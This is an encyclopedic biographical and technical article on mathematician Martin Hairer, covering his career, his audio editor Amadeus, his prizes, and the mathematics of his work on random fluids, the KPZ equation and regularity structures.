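# Martin Hairer: career, the theory of regularity structures, and views on AI in mathematics

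## Career: Geneva, Warwick, New York, London and Lausanne

Martin Hairer (born 14 November 1975) is an Austrian-British mathematician who works at the intersection of probability theory and differential equations. He is a professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and at Imperial College London, and he won the Fields Medal in 2014, at age 38. He is best known for the theory of regularity structures, which he published the same year. Physicists had for decades used random equations containing terms with no mathematical meaning, and the theory gives a large class of these equations an exact meaning. Hairer has also sold Amadeus, a sound editor for Macintosh computers, for more than two decades.

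Water soaking into a paper napkin, an example from Quanta Magazine's *In Noisy Equations, One Who Heard Music* (2014), helps to picture the equations. Let h(t, x) be how far the wet edge has advanced at time t and position x along the edge. A partial differential equation relates the rates at which such a quantity changes in several variables, here time and position. For example, the speed of the edge at each point might depend on its slope and curvature there. Creases in the paper and small changes of temperature also push the edge unpredictably. White noise is an idealised version of those pushes, in which the values at any two different points of space and time are independent, however close the points are. This makes it too rough to be an ordinary function, and only its averages over small regions make sense. A stochastic partial differential equation (SPDE) is a partial differential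 equation with random noise in it. The solution inherits some of the roughness, which is a problem because the equation for the napkin contains the square of the edge's slope, and a slope that rough has no square in the ordinary sense.

### Geneva: contests, degrees and a physics doctorate

For Hairer's twelfth birthday, in 1987, his father, a numerical analyst at the University of Geneva, gave him a pocket calculator that could run simple programs with 26 variables. A year later he had a Macintosh II, on which he drew fractals such as the Mandelbrot set. At 14 he wrote a program that solved ordinary differential equations, the simpler kind, in which a quantity changes with only one variable, usually time. He reached the national round of the European Union's contest for young scientists with it. The next year he won a prize in the European round for software that designed and simulated electrical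 circuits. At 16, his last year of eligibility, he entered the first version of Amadeus. *The equation tamer*, Saraga's profile of him for the magazine of the Swiss National Science Foundation, quotes him as saying that he "was not a gifted child". He also told Quanta Magazine that he had been no prodigy, though both statements are hard to reconcile with his contest record.

He stayed in Geneva for university. In his curriculum vitae, Hairer (2022) lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics in July 1998, a master's degree in physics that October and a doctorate in physics in November 2001. Jean-Pierre Eckmann, a mathematical physicist, supervised his doctoral thesis on the long-time behaviour of SPDEs.

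In 2000 Eckmann and Hairer published a long study of chains of oscillators away from thermal equilibrium. In 2001 they turned to the invariant measures of stochastic partial differential equations (SPDEs). An invariant measure is a probability distribution over a system's possible states such that, if the starting state is drawn from it, the state at any later time has the same distribution. Eckmann and Hairer studied these measures for equations on unbounded domains, and then the uniqueness of the measure for an equation with degenerate noise, which acts directly on only part of the system. Uniqueness matters because, if there were two invariant measures, the system's long-run statistics could depend on where it started.

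Hairer later thanked his supervisor for "teaching me what makes a good mathematical problem", in his remarks for the Breakthrough Prize's *Martin Hairer*.

According to Quanta Magazine, Hairer was drawn to mathematics, physics and computer science until his early twenties, and his doctoral project decided him on mathematics. The equations interested him more than the phenomena did. Physicists had tricks for getting numbers out of ill-defined expressions, and the numbers were usually right, but nobody could say what the objects in the equations were. He told the magazine he was intrigued that one could "derive these equations that don't make sense". He was also drawn to the permanence of mathematics, since theorems from two thousand years ago are still true, unlike the physics of that time. He said he could probably defend the reasoning behind a physical theory, "but I wouldn't defend it with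 my life".

Hairer's move from physics to mathematics was a fairly small change, because his first degree was in mathematics and his work with Eckmann already consisted of theorems about stochastic partial differential equations.

### Warwick, with a year in New York

In October 2002 Hairer went to the Mathematics Research Centre at the University of Warwick on a fellowship from the Swiss National Science Foundation. A second Swiss fellowship kept him there until October 2004. The foundation then awarded him another two years, but he could not accept because they clashed with the lectureship Warwick had given him. He became an associate professor in 2006 and a reader, a senior rank below full professor, in 2007.

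Hairer records that he was an associate professor at the Courant Institute, New York University's mathematics institute, from January 2009 to January 2010. He then returned to Warwick as a full professor. Saraga's 2014 statement that Hairer had been at Warwick ever since his fellowships leaves out this year.

Hairer did most of the work behind his later prizes during his years at Warwick. In 2004 he and Jonathan Mattingly of Duke University found the key idea for solving a problem about randomly stirred fluids. In 2011 he solved the KPZ equation, a model of growing interfaces, and in October of that year he had the idea that developed into regularity structures. He also built up a research group. By May 2022 eleven doctoral students had finished under his sole or joint supervision, eight of them before he left Warwick. One of them, David Kelly, told Quanta Magazine that when he brought a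 question to Hairer's office, Hairer would look into the distance for ten seconds, then take a sheet of paper and write three pages of detailed notes, fit for a textbook.

In April 2014 Hairer became Regius Professor of Mathematics at Warwick, a chair granted by the British Crown. His Fields Medal was announced four months later, though he had known about it since a visit to Columbia University in February. In an interview after the medal ceremony, Times Higher Education's *HE & me* (2014), he defended his university, complaining that too many people still considered every British institution except Oxford and Cambridge second-rate.

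### London and Lausanne

Hairer left Warwick in October 2017 for the chair in probability and stochastic analysis at Imperial College London, and took his research group with him. Dunning interviewed him on his arrival for *Fields medallist mathematician joins Imperial*. Hairer explained his work using the example of a magnet heated to just below the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. The directions of its microscopic grains then fluctuate strongly, and more wildly the closer one looks. He named neural networks as an exciting area outside his own. He said people could build them without knowing exactly how they worked or why they went wrong, and he expected this to lead to interesting mathematical questions, though he could not yet say which. In March 2019 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, awarded him a five-year research professorship worth £1.2 million.

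EPFL appointed him full professor of mathematics from 1 November 2022. He kept his post in London, and *Martin Hairer's homepage* describes him as professor of pure mathematics at both institutions. His interests listed there now include "AI4Math", the use of AI in mathematics, as well as SPDEs and Euclidean quantum field theory. In Lausanne he holds the Chair of Probability and Partial Differential Equations and teaches an introduction to SPDEs and a first course in probability. He is also one of 14 principal investigators in a project of the Simons Foundation, a New York funder of basic science. The project in a sense returns him to physics, which he left because its equations were ill-defined. It aims to give quantum field theory a unified foundation in terms of probability, according to EPFL's *Martin Hairer joins Simons collaboration on Quantum Field Theory* (2025).

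The other half of Hairer's job in Lausanne is directing the Bernoulli Center for Fundamental Studies, an EPFL institute that invites researchers from elsewhere for long programmes on a chosen topic and runs shorter workshops for people nearby. He joined Emmanuel Abbé as co-director on 1 January 2023, according to the Center's announcement, *Martin Hairer appointed Co-Director*, and has been sole director since 2024, according to its list of directors. The Center still described him as director in February 2026, when it shared a newspaper interview about AI and mathematical research that he gave around the time of First Proof, a test of AI systems that he helped to write.

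Hairer has also done committee work for the profession, and his largest such task was probably chairing the programme committee of the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians, the meeting held every four years at which the Fields Medals are announced. The congress was planned for St Petersburg but took place online.

### Amadeus

At 16, Hairer was interested in the physics of sound, and in Pink Floyd and the Beatles. He recorded musical notes, studied their waveforms on the screen, and tried to write software that would identify the notes in a recording. This was too difficult, but the attempt produced a sound editor, a program for manipulating recordings, which he entered in the contest as Amadeus. Quanta Magazine reports that the program was good enough for the European level, but the judges did not allow him to go through a second time.

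Hairer kept working on Amadeus, quite intensely by his own account, as an undergraduate and a doctoral student. He told Times Higher Education that it became commercially successful around the time of his doctorate. He trades as HairerSoft. According to the company's 2007 announcement, Amadeus Pro 1.0 could record and edit several tracks at once, remove noise, convert files in batches and run third-party audio plug-ins. It worked directly on the disk and stored a copy of the waveform's outline, so edits stayed fast even on recordings above the usual limit of two gigabytes. HairerSoft recommended it especially for transferring vinyl records to CD. It cost 40 US dollars, or 25 for owners of the previous version.

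That year Macworld, then the leading magazine for Macintosh users, gave version 1.1 one of its Editors' Choice awards. CreativePro's *Macworld Unveils the 2007 Eddy Award Winners* (2008) lists 32 winners, including the first iPhone and Apple's Logic Studio.

Disc jockeys, sound engineers, music producers and games companies have all used the program. Reviewers on Apple's App Store mention using it for podcasts, voice-overs and digitising old records, and one had used it for about 15 years. It also has a following that its author may not have planned for, among people who use VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. All or nearly all of its functions can be reached through menus and keyboard commands, and the American Foundation for the Blind's *An Introduction to the Amadeus Pro Audio Editor from HairerSoft* recommends it to VoiceOver users.

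By 2014 Hairer described Amadeus as a hobby for which he had had little time in the past two or three years. In 2017 he told Dunning that he was trying to keep it up to date. It was still on sale in 2026 for $59.99, with improved support for macOS Tahoe. The App Store listed it as *Amadeus Pro*, with Hairer as the seller.

Updates have become rare, though. According to users' comments on *Amadeus Pro for Mac*, a page in the software catalogue MacUpdate, the version number moved only from 2.8.13 to 2.8.14 between August 2023 and May 2026. The same users point out that Amadeus is still written for Intel processors, so newer Macs can run it only through a translation program, Rosetta, which Apple plans to withdraw from nearly all software with macOS 28. According to one commenter, Hairer has promised on his forum that the next major version will run directly on the new chips. It had no release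 date in May 2026.

Hairer's programming and mathematics have occasionally overlapped. His theorems do not depend on computers, but he finds small simulations help his intuition, according to the International Mathematical Union's *The Work of Martin Hairer*. He first came across wavelets, the compression technique that later gave him the idea for regularity structures, when he was considering them as a feature for Amadeus.

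### Prizes and honours

Hairer's first British prizes came in 2008, when he received the Whitehead Prize of the London Mathematical Society and a Philip Leverhulme Prize. His first major international prize was the 2013 Fermat Prize, which the Institut de Mathématiques de Toulouse awards every two years. He shared it with Camillo De Lellis, who works on the equations of fluids and on minimal surfaces. According to the Unione Matematica Italiana's *Fermat Prize 2013 awarded to de Lellis and Hairer*, the jury honoured Hairer for his analysis of SPDEs, especially the regularity of their solutions and their convergence to equilibrium. Regularity means how smooth or rough a solution is. Convergence to equilibrium concerns long-time behaviour, which he had studied since his thesis. The jury did not mention regularity structures by name. A preliminary version of the paper on them was in circulation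 by early 2013, but *Inventiones Mathematicae* did not publish it until March 2014.

In August 2014, Hairer received the Fields Medal in Seoul. The International Mathematical Union gives the medal every four years to a few people under 40, and many mathematicians consider it the field's highest honour. He was the eighth winner based in the United Kingdom. The Union's *Fields Medallists 2014 awardees with brief citations* cites his contributions to the theory of SPDEs and "in particular" the creation of regularity structures. The longer description after the citation credits his work with Mattingly on random fluids and then his general theory, which gave many SPDEs from physics a rigorous meaning for the first time. He had not expected to win, and told Quanta Magazine that a medallist becomes something like "an ambassador of mathematics".

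Hairer's largest prize was the Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics, worth three million US dollars. He was its only winner for 2021, as Dunning reported in *Imperial mathematician scoops $3m Breakthrough Prize*. The prize recognised his "transformative contributions to the theory of stochastic analysis", the branch of mathematics that deals with random processes, and the citation again singled out regularity structures. Sources disagree about the year because the foundation announced the 2021 prize in September 2020. Plus' *Congratulations to Martin Hairer!* (2020) reported it on the 11th of that month. Hairer's curriculum vitae lists the prize under 2020, and EPFL lists it under 2021.

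In 2022 he received the King Faisal Prize, a Saudi award. The prize's biography of him emphasizes the theory of regularity structures as a way to give precise meaning to equations that had been beyond the reach of mathematical analysis. In 2025 he received the Sylvester Medal, the Royal Society's award for mathematical research, according to EPFL's *Martin Hairer*. The Royal Society, which had elected him a fellow in 2014, credits him with a toolkit for SPDEs that mathematicians had thought inaccessible, and cites both his treatment of the KPZ equation and the broader theory. In 2026 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences made him an international honorary member.

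In 2016 the British Crown made Hairer an honorary Knight Commander of the Order of the British Empire. Honorary awards are for foreign nationals and do not carry the title "Sir". His knighthood became substantive in 2019, which gave him the title. The International Mathematical Union had described him only as an Austrian citizen in 2014, but he now holds British nationality as well.

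## Two results before the general theory: random fluids and the KPZ equation

### A fluid stirred at random

In his early work with Eckmann, Hairer studied when a randomly driven system has only one invariant measure. By 2004 several groups were competing to settle this for a two-dimensional fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, Hairer had the decisive idea on a train on his way to meet Jonathan Mattingly. The *Annals of Mathematics* published their proof in 2006.

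The Navier-Stokes equations describe the velocity u and the pressure p of an incompressible fluid:

∂ₜu + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + ξ, div u = 0.

The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries itself along, and it makes the equation nonlinear because u appears in it twice. The term νΔu describes the fluid's internal friction, where ν is the viscosity. The random force ξ is independent from one instant to the next but smooth in space. The fluid fills a torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined, so fluid that leaves on the right comes back in on the left. Any flow on the torus is a sum of waves, or modes. Each mode has a label k = (k₁, k₂), a pair of whole numbers that count its oscillations across the square in each direction.

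Ergodicity means that the average of a measurement over a long time equals its average over all possible states, weighted by the invariant measure. If μ is the only invariant measure, then for any bounded continuous function φ of the state, and for μ-almost every starting state,

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ φ(uₜ) dt → ∫ φ dμ as T → ∞.

Physicists usually assume, when they discuss turbulence, that a randomly forced fluid has exactly one invariant measure. At least one exists because friction keeps the energy from building up. The hard part is showing that there is only one.

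When noise acts strongly enough on every mode, two copies of the fluid that start close together soon have nearly the same distribution. More precisely, the system has the strong Feller property, meaning that the expected value of a function φ of the fluid's state at a later time depends continuously on the starting state, even if φ has jumps. If the system can also reach every region of its state space, a standard argument shows that it has at most one invariant measure. But stirring a fluid with a spoon adds energy at one large scale, so a realistic force acts on only a few of the infinitely many modes. There was no general method for proving the strong Feller property in that case, and it often fails.

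Hairer and Mattingly, in *Ergodicity of the 2D Navier-Stokes equations with degenerate stochastic forcing*, relied on the nonlinear term to carry the noise to the other modes. Let wₖ be the strength of mode k in the fluid's vorticity, its local rate of rotation. Without the noise, wₖ changes at the rate

−ν|k|²wₖ − (1/4π) Σ ⟨j^⊥, ℓ⟩ (1/|ℓ|² − 1/|j|²) wⱼ w_ℓ,

where the sum runs over all pairs with j + ℓ = k, and j^⊥ is j turned through a right angle. So modes j and ℓ together drive the mode j + ℓ, with two exceptions. The factor ⟨j^⊥, ℓ⟩ is zero if j and ℓ are parallel, and the bracket after it is zero if they have the same length. Suppose the force acts on (1, 0) and (1, 1), and on their negatives, which describe the same waves shifted sideways. Then (1, 1) and (1, 0) pass noise to (2, 1), while (1, 1) and (−1, 0) pass it to (0, 1). From there it reaches (1, 2), and eventually every mode.

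The theorem turns this into a condition that one can check by hand. If the forced modes include two of different lengths, and adding and subtracting forced modes produces every pair of whole numbers, then the equation has exactly one invariant measure, whatever the viscosity. Four independent random forces are enough, as in the example. If the force acts on (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the condition fails, because these modes have equal length and never interact, so the noise does not spread to other modes. It also fails for (2, 0) and (2, 2), which can only produce pairs of even numbers. A flow that starts with only such even modes never develops others, and at low viscosity Hairer and Mattingly expect several invariant measures in such cases.

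Even when the noise reaches every mode, it may arrive too weakly at the fine scales for the strong Feller property to hold. Hairer and Mattingly therefore replaced that property with a weaker one. They illustrate the difference with two numbers x and y, of which only x receives noise:

dx = −x dt + dW, dy = −y dt.

The sign of y never changes, so a measurement of that sign jumps at y = 0 however long one waits, and the system is not strong Feller. This does no harm, because y shrinks to zero anyway and there is still only one equilibrium. The *asymptotic* strong Feller property allows for this. Write Pₜφ(x) for the expected value of φ at time t when the system starts at x. The property holds if, along a sequence of times,

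|∇Pₜφ(x)| ≤ C(‖x‖) (sup|φ| + δₜ sup|∇φ|), with δₜ → 0.

Without its last term, this bound is a standard test for the strong Feller property. The extra term allows the system to depend on fine details of its starting state, as long as that dependence fades over time. In the fluid, randomness smooths out the large scales and friction damps the small ones, and δₜ shrinks exponentially.

The rest of the proof is short. If the asymptotic property holds at some state, two different ergodic invariant measures cannot both give positive probability to every neighbourhood of that state. But every invariant measure of the fluid gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the state of rest, since there is always some chance that the force stays weak long enough for friction to bring the fluid almost to a halt. The fluid therefore has only one invariant measure.

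Part of this strategy was already in Eckmann and Hairer's 2001 paper, *Uniqueness of the Invariant Measure for a Stochastic PDE*, which studied the Ginzburg-Landau equation, ∂ₜu = ∂ₓ²u + u − u³, with noise acting only above some frequency. The cubic term combines frequencies three at a time, so high ones can drive low ones (for instance, 3,001,001 + 2,001,000 − 5,002,000 = 1). They proved the strong Feller property, but had to force every high frequency to do so, and they suggested that ideas from work on Navier-Stokes might remove this requirement. Most of that work had the opposite restriction: it needed noise on all the unstable modes, which grow in number as the viscosity falls. The 2006 theorem needs neither condition, so it covers turbulent flow with a fixed, simple kind of stirring.

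### Why the KPZ equation has no ordinary meaning

The force on the fluid was smooth in space, so every term in the equation made sense from the start. This is not true of the equation that the physicists Mehran Kardar, Giorgio Parisi and Yi-Cheng Zhang proposed in 1986 for the height h(t, x) of a growing interface:

∂ₜh = ∂ₓ²h + (∂ₓh)² + ξ.

SciLogs' *The rough worlds of Martin Hairer* explains the terms of the KPZ equation using particles falling onto a surface. The noise ξ is the random arrival of particles, the second derivative smooths out tall thin spikes, and the square of the slope makes bumps grow sideways as well as up. Here ξ is white noise in both space and time, and the squared slope causes the difficulty.

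White noise is a distribution, an object defined only through its averages against smooth test functions. Its roughness can be measured by averaging over small patches of width λ and duration λ². The duration is λ² because the equation balances one derivative in time against two in space. A distribution has negative regularity α if these averages grow no faster than λ^α as λ shrinks. An ordinary function has regularity α between 0 and 1 if its values at points a distance λ apart differ by at most a multiple of λ^α.

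In one space dimension the patch has area λ³. The average of white noise over it has variance λ⁻³, so its typical size is λ^(−3/2). The noise therefore has regularity just below −3/2, rather than exactly −3/2, because the bound must hold at all points at once. Solving the heat equation adds 2, so h has regularity just below 1/2, like the path of a Brownian motion. Taking a derivative subtracts 1, so the slope ∂ₓh has regularity just below −1/2.

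One can multiply two such objects in general only if their regularities sum to more than zero. Above zero, the ordinary product of smooth functions extends continuously to all pairs with those regularities, and at or below zero no such extension exists (Chandra and Weber, 2015, *Stochastic PDEs, Regularity Structures, and Interacting Particle Systems*). For example, the waves cos(nx) converge to zero as distributions, because their averages over any fixed interval tend to zero as n grows, but their squares average ½. If squaring were continuous, the squares would converge to zero too. For the slope in the KPZ equation the sum is just below −1, so the rule does not define (∂ₓh)².

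### The Cole-Hopf transform and the infinite constant

There was an older way round the problem. Set Z = eʰ and apply the usual rules of calculus. Then ∂ₜZ = Z ∂ₜh, and ∂ₓ²Z = Z(∂ₓ²h + (∂ₓh)²), so the square disappears into the second derivative and

∂ₜZ = ∂ₓ²Z + Zξ.

This equation is linear. Although the noise now multiplies the solution, Itô's theory of stochastic integrals still gives a unique positive solution Z. One then *defines* h as log Z. In 1997, Lorenzo Bertini and Giambattista Giacomin showed that this h also describes the fluctuations of a system of particles hopping along a line with a slight bias, which was good evidence that it is the physically correct solution.

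To see which equation h solves, smooth the noise in space at a scale ε, so that every term is an ordinary function. Itô's chain rule contains a correction that ordinary calculus lacks, and with it the smoothed height satisfies

∂ₜh_ε = ∂ₓ²h_ε + (∂ₓh_ε)² − C_ε + ξ_ε,

where C_ε is a constant of order 1/ε. The count of regularities explains its size. At scale ε the slope is typically about ε^(−1/2), so its square is about 1/ε, and since squares are positive these contributions do not cancel. As ε tends to zero the square and the constant both grow without limit, but h_ε converges.

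This procedure, called renormalisation, subtracts terms that diverge as the smoothing disappears, so that the solutions have a limit. The subtraction is fairly harmless here because the right-hand side contains only derivatives of h. Subtracting C_ε therefore amounts to measuring the height from a platform that rises at speed C_ε, and Chandra and Weber describe it as a change of reference frame. The limit does not depend on how one smooths the noise, provided one chooses C_ε to match. Adding a finite amount to C_ε changes the solution only by a steady drift, so the equation has a family of solutions with one free parameter.

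The transform was still unsatisfying as a definition. It depends on the second derivative and the squared slope combining exactly into ∂ₓ²Z. If a small fourth-derivative term is added to the KPZ equation, as it might be in a slightly more realistic model, the equation for Z is no longer linear. The method also fails if the noise is smoothed in time as well as in space. Very few particle systems were known to converge to KPZ, because most of them have no usable version of the transform. The definition also did not explain in what sense h solves the original equation, a question that *Nonlinear fluctuations of weakly asymmetric interacting particle systems* (2013) traces back to Bertini and Giacomin.

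### Hairer's solution of 2011

In *Solving the KPZ equation* (2011), Hairer constructed the solution without the transform. Quanta Magazine reports that he worked out the core of the argument in less than two weeks.

His main tool was rough path theory, which Terry Lyons of Oxford had developed in the 1990s for equations of the form dY = f(Y) dX, where X is a rough signal in time. To solve one, it is necessary to integrate a function of Y against dX. If X and Y have regularity α, then dX has regularity α − 1, and the product rule requires 2α − 1 > 0. Brownian motion, just below ½, narrowly fails. Lyons's remedy was to supply the missing information separately. Given two rough functions Φ and X, one specifies a value for

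A(x, y) = ∫ₓʸ (Φ(z) − Φ(x)) dX(z)

as an extra piece of data, often called the area. The choice is not completely free, because the values on neighbouring intervals must fit together as those of an integral would:

A(x, z) − A(x, y) − A(y, z) = (Φ(y) − Φ(x)) (X(z) − X(y)).

This one integral is enough to define many others. Suppose that at small scales a function v looks like a multiple of Φ, so that v(y) − v(x) equals v′(x)(Φ(y) − Φ(x)) plus a smoother remainder. Here v′ is simply the local multiple and not an ordinary derivative. Then one can define ∫ v dX by cutting the interval into short pieces [x, y], adding up

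v(x)(X(y) − X(x)) + v′(x) A(x, y),

and letting the pieces shrink. The first term is the ordinary Riemann sum, which need not converge by itself. The second corrects it.

Others had used rough paths to handle roughness in time. Hairer instead fixed the time and used them in space, with position x along the interface as the variable.

He began by writing h as a sum of explicit terms and a remainder. The leading term X solves the equation with the square left out. The next solves a heat equation driven by the square of X's slope, and later terms come from products of the slopes of earlier ones. Hairer used binary trees to track which terms had been multiplied. A full series might not converge, so he stopped after four orders. Because the terms are explicit functions of the noise, he could show directly that each converges once a suitable constant is subtracted. The constant of order 1/ε appears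 at the first square. Two later constants grow like log(1/ε) but cancel exactly, which explains why nobody using the Cole-Hopf transform had seen them.

The remainder u is smoother than h, but its equation still contains a product that the usual theory can't define, that of ∂ₓu, with regularity just below ½ at best, and ∂ₓX, with regularity just below −½. The usual definition requires the two regularities to have a positive sum, and here the sum is below zero by an arbitrarily small amount. At small scales, ∂ₓu looks like a multiple of an explicit function Φ, the solution of ∂ₜΦ = ∂ₓ²Φ + ∂ₓ²X. Hairer constructed the area of Φ and X by a direct probabilistic calculation, then used rough path theory to define the product. With every term defined, he could write the equation for u as a fixed-point problem and show that repeated substitution converges to a unique solution over a short time.

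The theorem splits the solution of the KPZ equation into two steps. The first step constructs the finite list of explicit terms and areas from the noise, and includes all the probability and renormalisation. The second step constructs h from that list and the initial height. This step is deterministic and continuous, so if the lists for a sequence of approximations converge, the solutions do too. The resulting h agrees with the Cole-Hopf solution with probability one.

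An example without randomness shows why the continuity is useful. Hairer replaced ξ with a rapidly oscillating periodic force, n^(3/2) φ(nx + cn²t), where φ has mean zero. As n grows, X and Φ both tend to zero, but their area tends to K(y − x) for some number K, which is non-zero whenever c is non-zero and φ is not constant. After the diverging constants are subtracted, the limiting equation has an additional term 4K∂ₓh. As with the squares of cos(nx), oscillations that tend to zero still affect the limit, and the area captures this effect.

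The theorem also shows that if two interfaces have different starting heights but the same noise, their difference has regularity just below 3/2, even though each interface has regularity just below 1/2. The transform turns this into a statement about the ratio of two solutions of the linear equation, which is much harder to prove.

The construction alone guarantees a solution only up to a time at which h might become infinite. Hairer used the known Cole-Hopf solution to show that, with probability one, this never happens. He also assumed a periodic domain, in effect an interface around a circle. *Renormalized-Generalized Solutions for the KPZ Equation* (2012) listed the extension to the whole line as an open problem.

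The restriction to one space dimension is more fundamental. A rough path is a function of a single variable, and the sums that define its integral run along a line from one point to the next. At a fixed time, the height of a one-dimensional interface is such a function, but in two or three dimensions there is no single line to follow. Hairer had the idea for regularity structures, which do not need such a line, a month after he posted the KPZ paper.

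## How regularity structures work

### Taylor polynomials and wavelets

Hairer had studied the KPZ equation by comparing its solutions with explicit functions of the noise. Regularity structures extend this method to any number of dimensions. The theory starts from the Taylor polynomial.

Near a point x, a smooth function f(y) is close to f(x) + f′(x)(y − x) + ½f″(x)(y − x)² + …, and keeping more powers of y − x makes the error shrink faster as y approaches x. This doesn't work for an equation like KPZ, whose solutions are too rough to have even a first derivative. At small scales, though, the solutions resemble expressions that one can compute from the noise alone. In *A theory of regularity structures* (2014), Hairer added these expressions to the powers of y − x. Combinations of the powers and the new expressions approximate the solutions near each point to as high an order as one likes,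 and in this sense the solutions are smooth.

It is difficult to reconstruct a single object from the local approximations. A distribution has no values at points, so one cannot read off the constant term of each expansion. Quanta Magazine reports that Hairer thought of a solution based on wavelets in October 2011, while walking from the common room of Warwick's mathematics department to his office. Wavelets are short oscillations used to compress sound and images. They represent a signal scale by scale, using copies half as wide, then a quarter as wide, and so on. Each wide copy is a finite sum of narrower ones. Hairer realised that he could assemble a distribution in a similar way, from approximations around the points of finer and finer grids. He told the magazine that he "sort of knew it would work", although he had to look up the exact definition of a wavelet in a textbook.

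### An example from quantum field theory

Hairer's main new application was the dynamical Φ⁴₃ model,

∂ₜΦ = ΔΦ − Φ³ + ξ,

where Φ depends on time and on a position in a three-dimensional box with opposite faces joined, and ξ is white noise in space and time. The equation comes from quantum field theory. Its invariant measure should be the Φ⁴₃ measure, which mathematical physicists had constructed by other means by the 1970s. (Hairer's question in First Proof concerns the same measure.) Hairer also conjectured that the equation describes a three-dimensional magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism.

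In three space dimensions, a patch of width λ and duration λ² has volume λ⁵, so the noise has regularity just below −5/2. Solving the heat equation adds 2, so without the cubic term the solution would have regularity just below −1/2 and be a distribution, not a function. In the KPZ equation, the height is continuous and only its slope is this rough, but here the equation contains the cube of an unknown that is itself this rough.

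### Symbols and their degrees

Hairer begins by writing down all the products that he will need as formal symbols, without asking whether they exist. Let Ξ stand for the noise and I(τ) for the solution of the heat equation with τ as its source, and write Ψ for I(Ξ). The equation then takes the form

Φ = I(Ξ − Φ³) + ordinary polynomials.

Substituting the right-hand side into itself produces Ψ, then I(Ψ³), then products such as Ψ²I(Ψ³), and so on. The constant 1 and the coordinates Xᵢ are also on the list, because the smooth part of the solution still needs an ordinary Taylor polynomial. Every symbol has a degree, which is the regularity one would expect of the object it stands for. The noise has degree just below −5/2, I adds 2, and the degree of a product is the sum of the degrees of its factors. These are all the symbols of negative degree:

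| Symbols | Degree just below |
|---|---|
| Ξ | −5/2 |
| Ψ³ | −3/2 |
| Ψ² | −1 |
| Ψ and Ψ²I(Ψ³) | −1/2 |
| ΨI(Ψ³), Ψ²I(Ψ²) and XᵢΨ² | 0 |

The list is finite because the equation is subcritical. Longer symbols arise when I(Ψ³) replaces a factor Ψ. In d space dimensions, Ψ has degree 1 − d/2 and I(Ψ³) has degree 5 − 3d/2, so each replacement raises the degree by 4 − d. For d = 3, the degree rises by 1 each time and soon becomes positive. For d = 4, it stays the same, which gives infinitely many symbols of equal degree, and for d = 5, the degrees fall without limit.

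Zooming in on the equation gives the same threshold. Chandra and Weber rescale the solution to λ^(d/2 − 1) Φ(λ²t, λx). This leaves the heat equation and the statistics of the noise unchanged but multiplies the cubic term by λ^(4 − d). If d is less than 4, that factor vanishes as λ tends to zero, and the solution looks more and more like Ψ.

The symbols also need rules for moving the base point. For ordinary powers, with h = x₁ − x₀,

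(y − x₀)² = (y − x₁)² + 2h(y − x₁) + h².

The leading term keeps its coefficient, and only lower powers are added. Hairer requires the same of the new symbols. A *regularity structure* consists of a set of degrees, a space of combinations of symbols with those degrees, and a group of linear maps for moving the base point. These maps may add only terms of lower degree to a symbol. In the example, moving the base point turns I(Ψ³) into I(Ψ³) + c·1 for some number c, and Ψ²I(Ψ³) into Ψ²I(Ψ³) + cΨ².

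### Models

A *model* gives the symbols their content. For every base point x, it assigns to each symbol τ an actual distribution Πₓτ. Take a smooth test function, squeeze it to width λ and duration λ² around x while keeping its total weight fixed, and call the result ηₓ^λ. The model must satisfy

|(Πₓτ)(ηₓ^λ)| ≤ Cλ^|τ|,

where |τ| is the degree of τ. A symbol of degree 2 therefore vanishes quadratically at the base point, as (y − x)² does. A symbol of negative degree may grow as one zooms in, but no faster than its degree allows. The model also specifies the map Γₓᵧ that turns an expansion around y into one around x, and it must satisfy ΠₓΓₓᵧ = Πᵧ, so that both expansions describe the same distribution.

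For example, I(Ψ³) has degree just below ½, so its distribution must vanish at x. To ensure this, one solves the heat equation with Ψ³ as its source and subtracts the solution's value at x. Moving the base point changes the value to subtract, which gives rise to the number c.

The theory avoids the product rule by allowing models that do not respect multiplication. The distribution a model assigns to Ψ² need not be the square of the one it assigns to Ψ, which may have no square. In *Introduction to Regularity Structures*, Hairer (2014) illustrates this by assigning √(2c) sin(nx) to a symbol and 2c sin²(nx) to its square. In the limit of large n, the symbol represents zero and its square represents c. If the expansions of two functions f₁ and f₂ contain this symbol with coefficients a and b, the theory gives their product as f₁f₂ + c·ab.

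### Modelled distributions and reconstruction

A *modelled distribution* attaches a combination of symbols f(x) to every point x, just as a smooth function has a Taylor polynomial at every point. The coefficients must vary consistently. If one moves the expansion at y over to x, its coefficients for symbols of degree α may differ from those of f(x) by at most C|x − y|^(γ − α). The number γ is the order up to which the expansion is accurate. For Φ⁴₃, an expansion to an order just above 1 has only five terms:

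Φ = Ψ + u·1 − I(Ψ³) − 3u I(Ψ²) + v·X.

Only the function u and the vector v are unknown. The vector v appears where the gradient of u normally would, but u is too rough to have a gradient.

The *reconstruction theorem* recovers a distribution from such expansions. If γ is positive, there is exactly one distribution Rf such that, around every point x,

|(Rf − Πₓf(x))(ηₓ^λ)| ≤ Cλ^γ.

The reconstruction Rf is unique when γ is positive. If two distributions satisfied the bound, their difference, averaged over a patch of width λ around any point, would be at most 2Cλ^γ. The average of this difference against a fixed test function is the limit of weighted averages over such patches as λ shrinks, so it must be zero. When γ is negative, Rf is not unique, because one can add any distribution of regularity γ to it without breaking the bound. Caravenna and Zambotti (2020) prove in *Hairer's Reconstruction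 Theorem without Regularity Structures* that a suitable distribution still exists in that case.

Hairer uses wavelets to prove existence. He lays down a grid of spacing 2⁻ⁿ, tests the expansion at each grid point against a function of width 2⁻ⁿ, and adds up the results. Going to the next finer grid changes the total by an amount that shrinks like 2^(−γn), because the expansions at neighbouring points nearly agree. For positive γ these changes have a finite sum, so the totals converge.

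### Solving the equation

The SPDE now becomes an equation for the expansion of Φ. To cube Φ, one multiplies its expansion by itself at each point, using the multiplication table of the symbols. This loses accuracy because the expansion of Φ begins at degree −1/2. Each further factor of Φ lowers the order by 1/2, so an expansion of order γ has a cube of order γ − 1. Reconstruction works only if the cube has positive order, so γ must be above 1. Solving the heat equation then raises the order by 2. Hairer proved this by extending the Schauder estimates, a classical result about smooth functions, to every level of the expansion.

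Solving the heat equation thus gains more regularity than cubing loses, and over a short enough time repeated substitution converges to a unique solution. This solution depends continuously on the model. If the noise is a continuous function and the model uses ordinary multiplication, reconstruction gives the ordinary solution of the equation.

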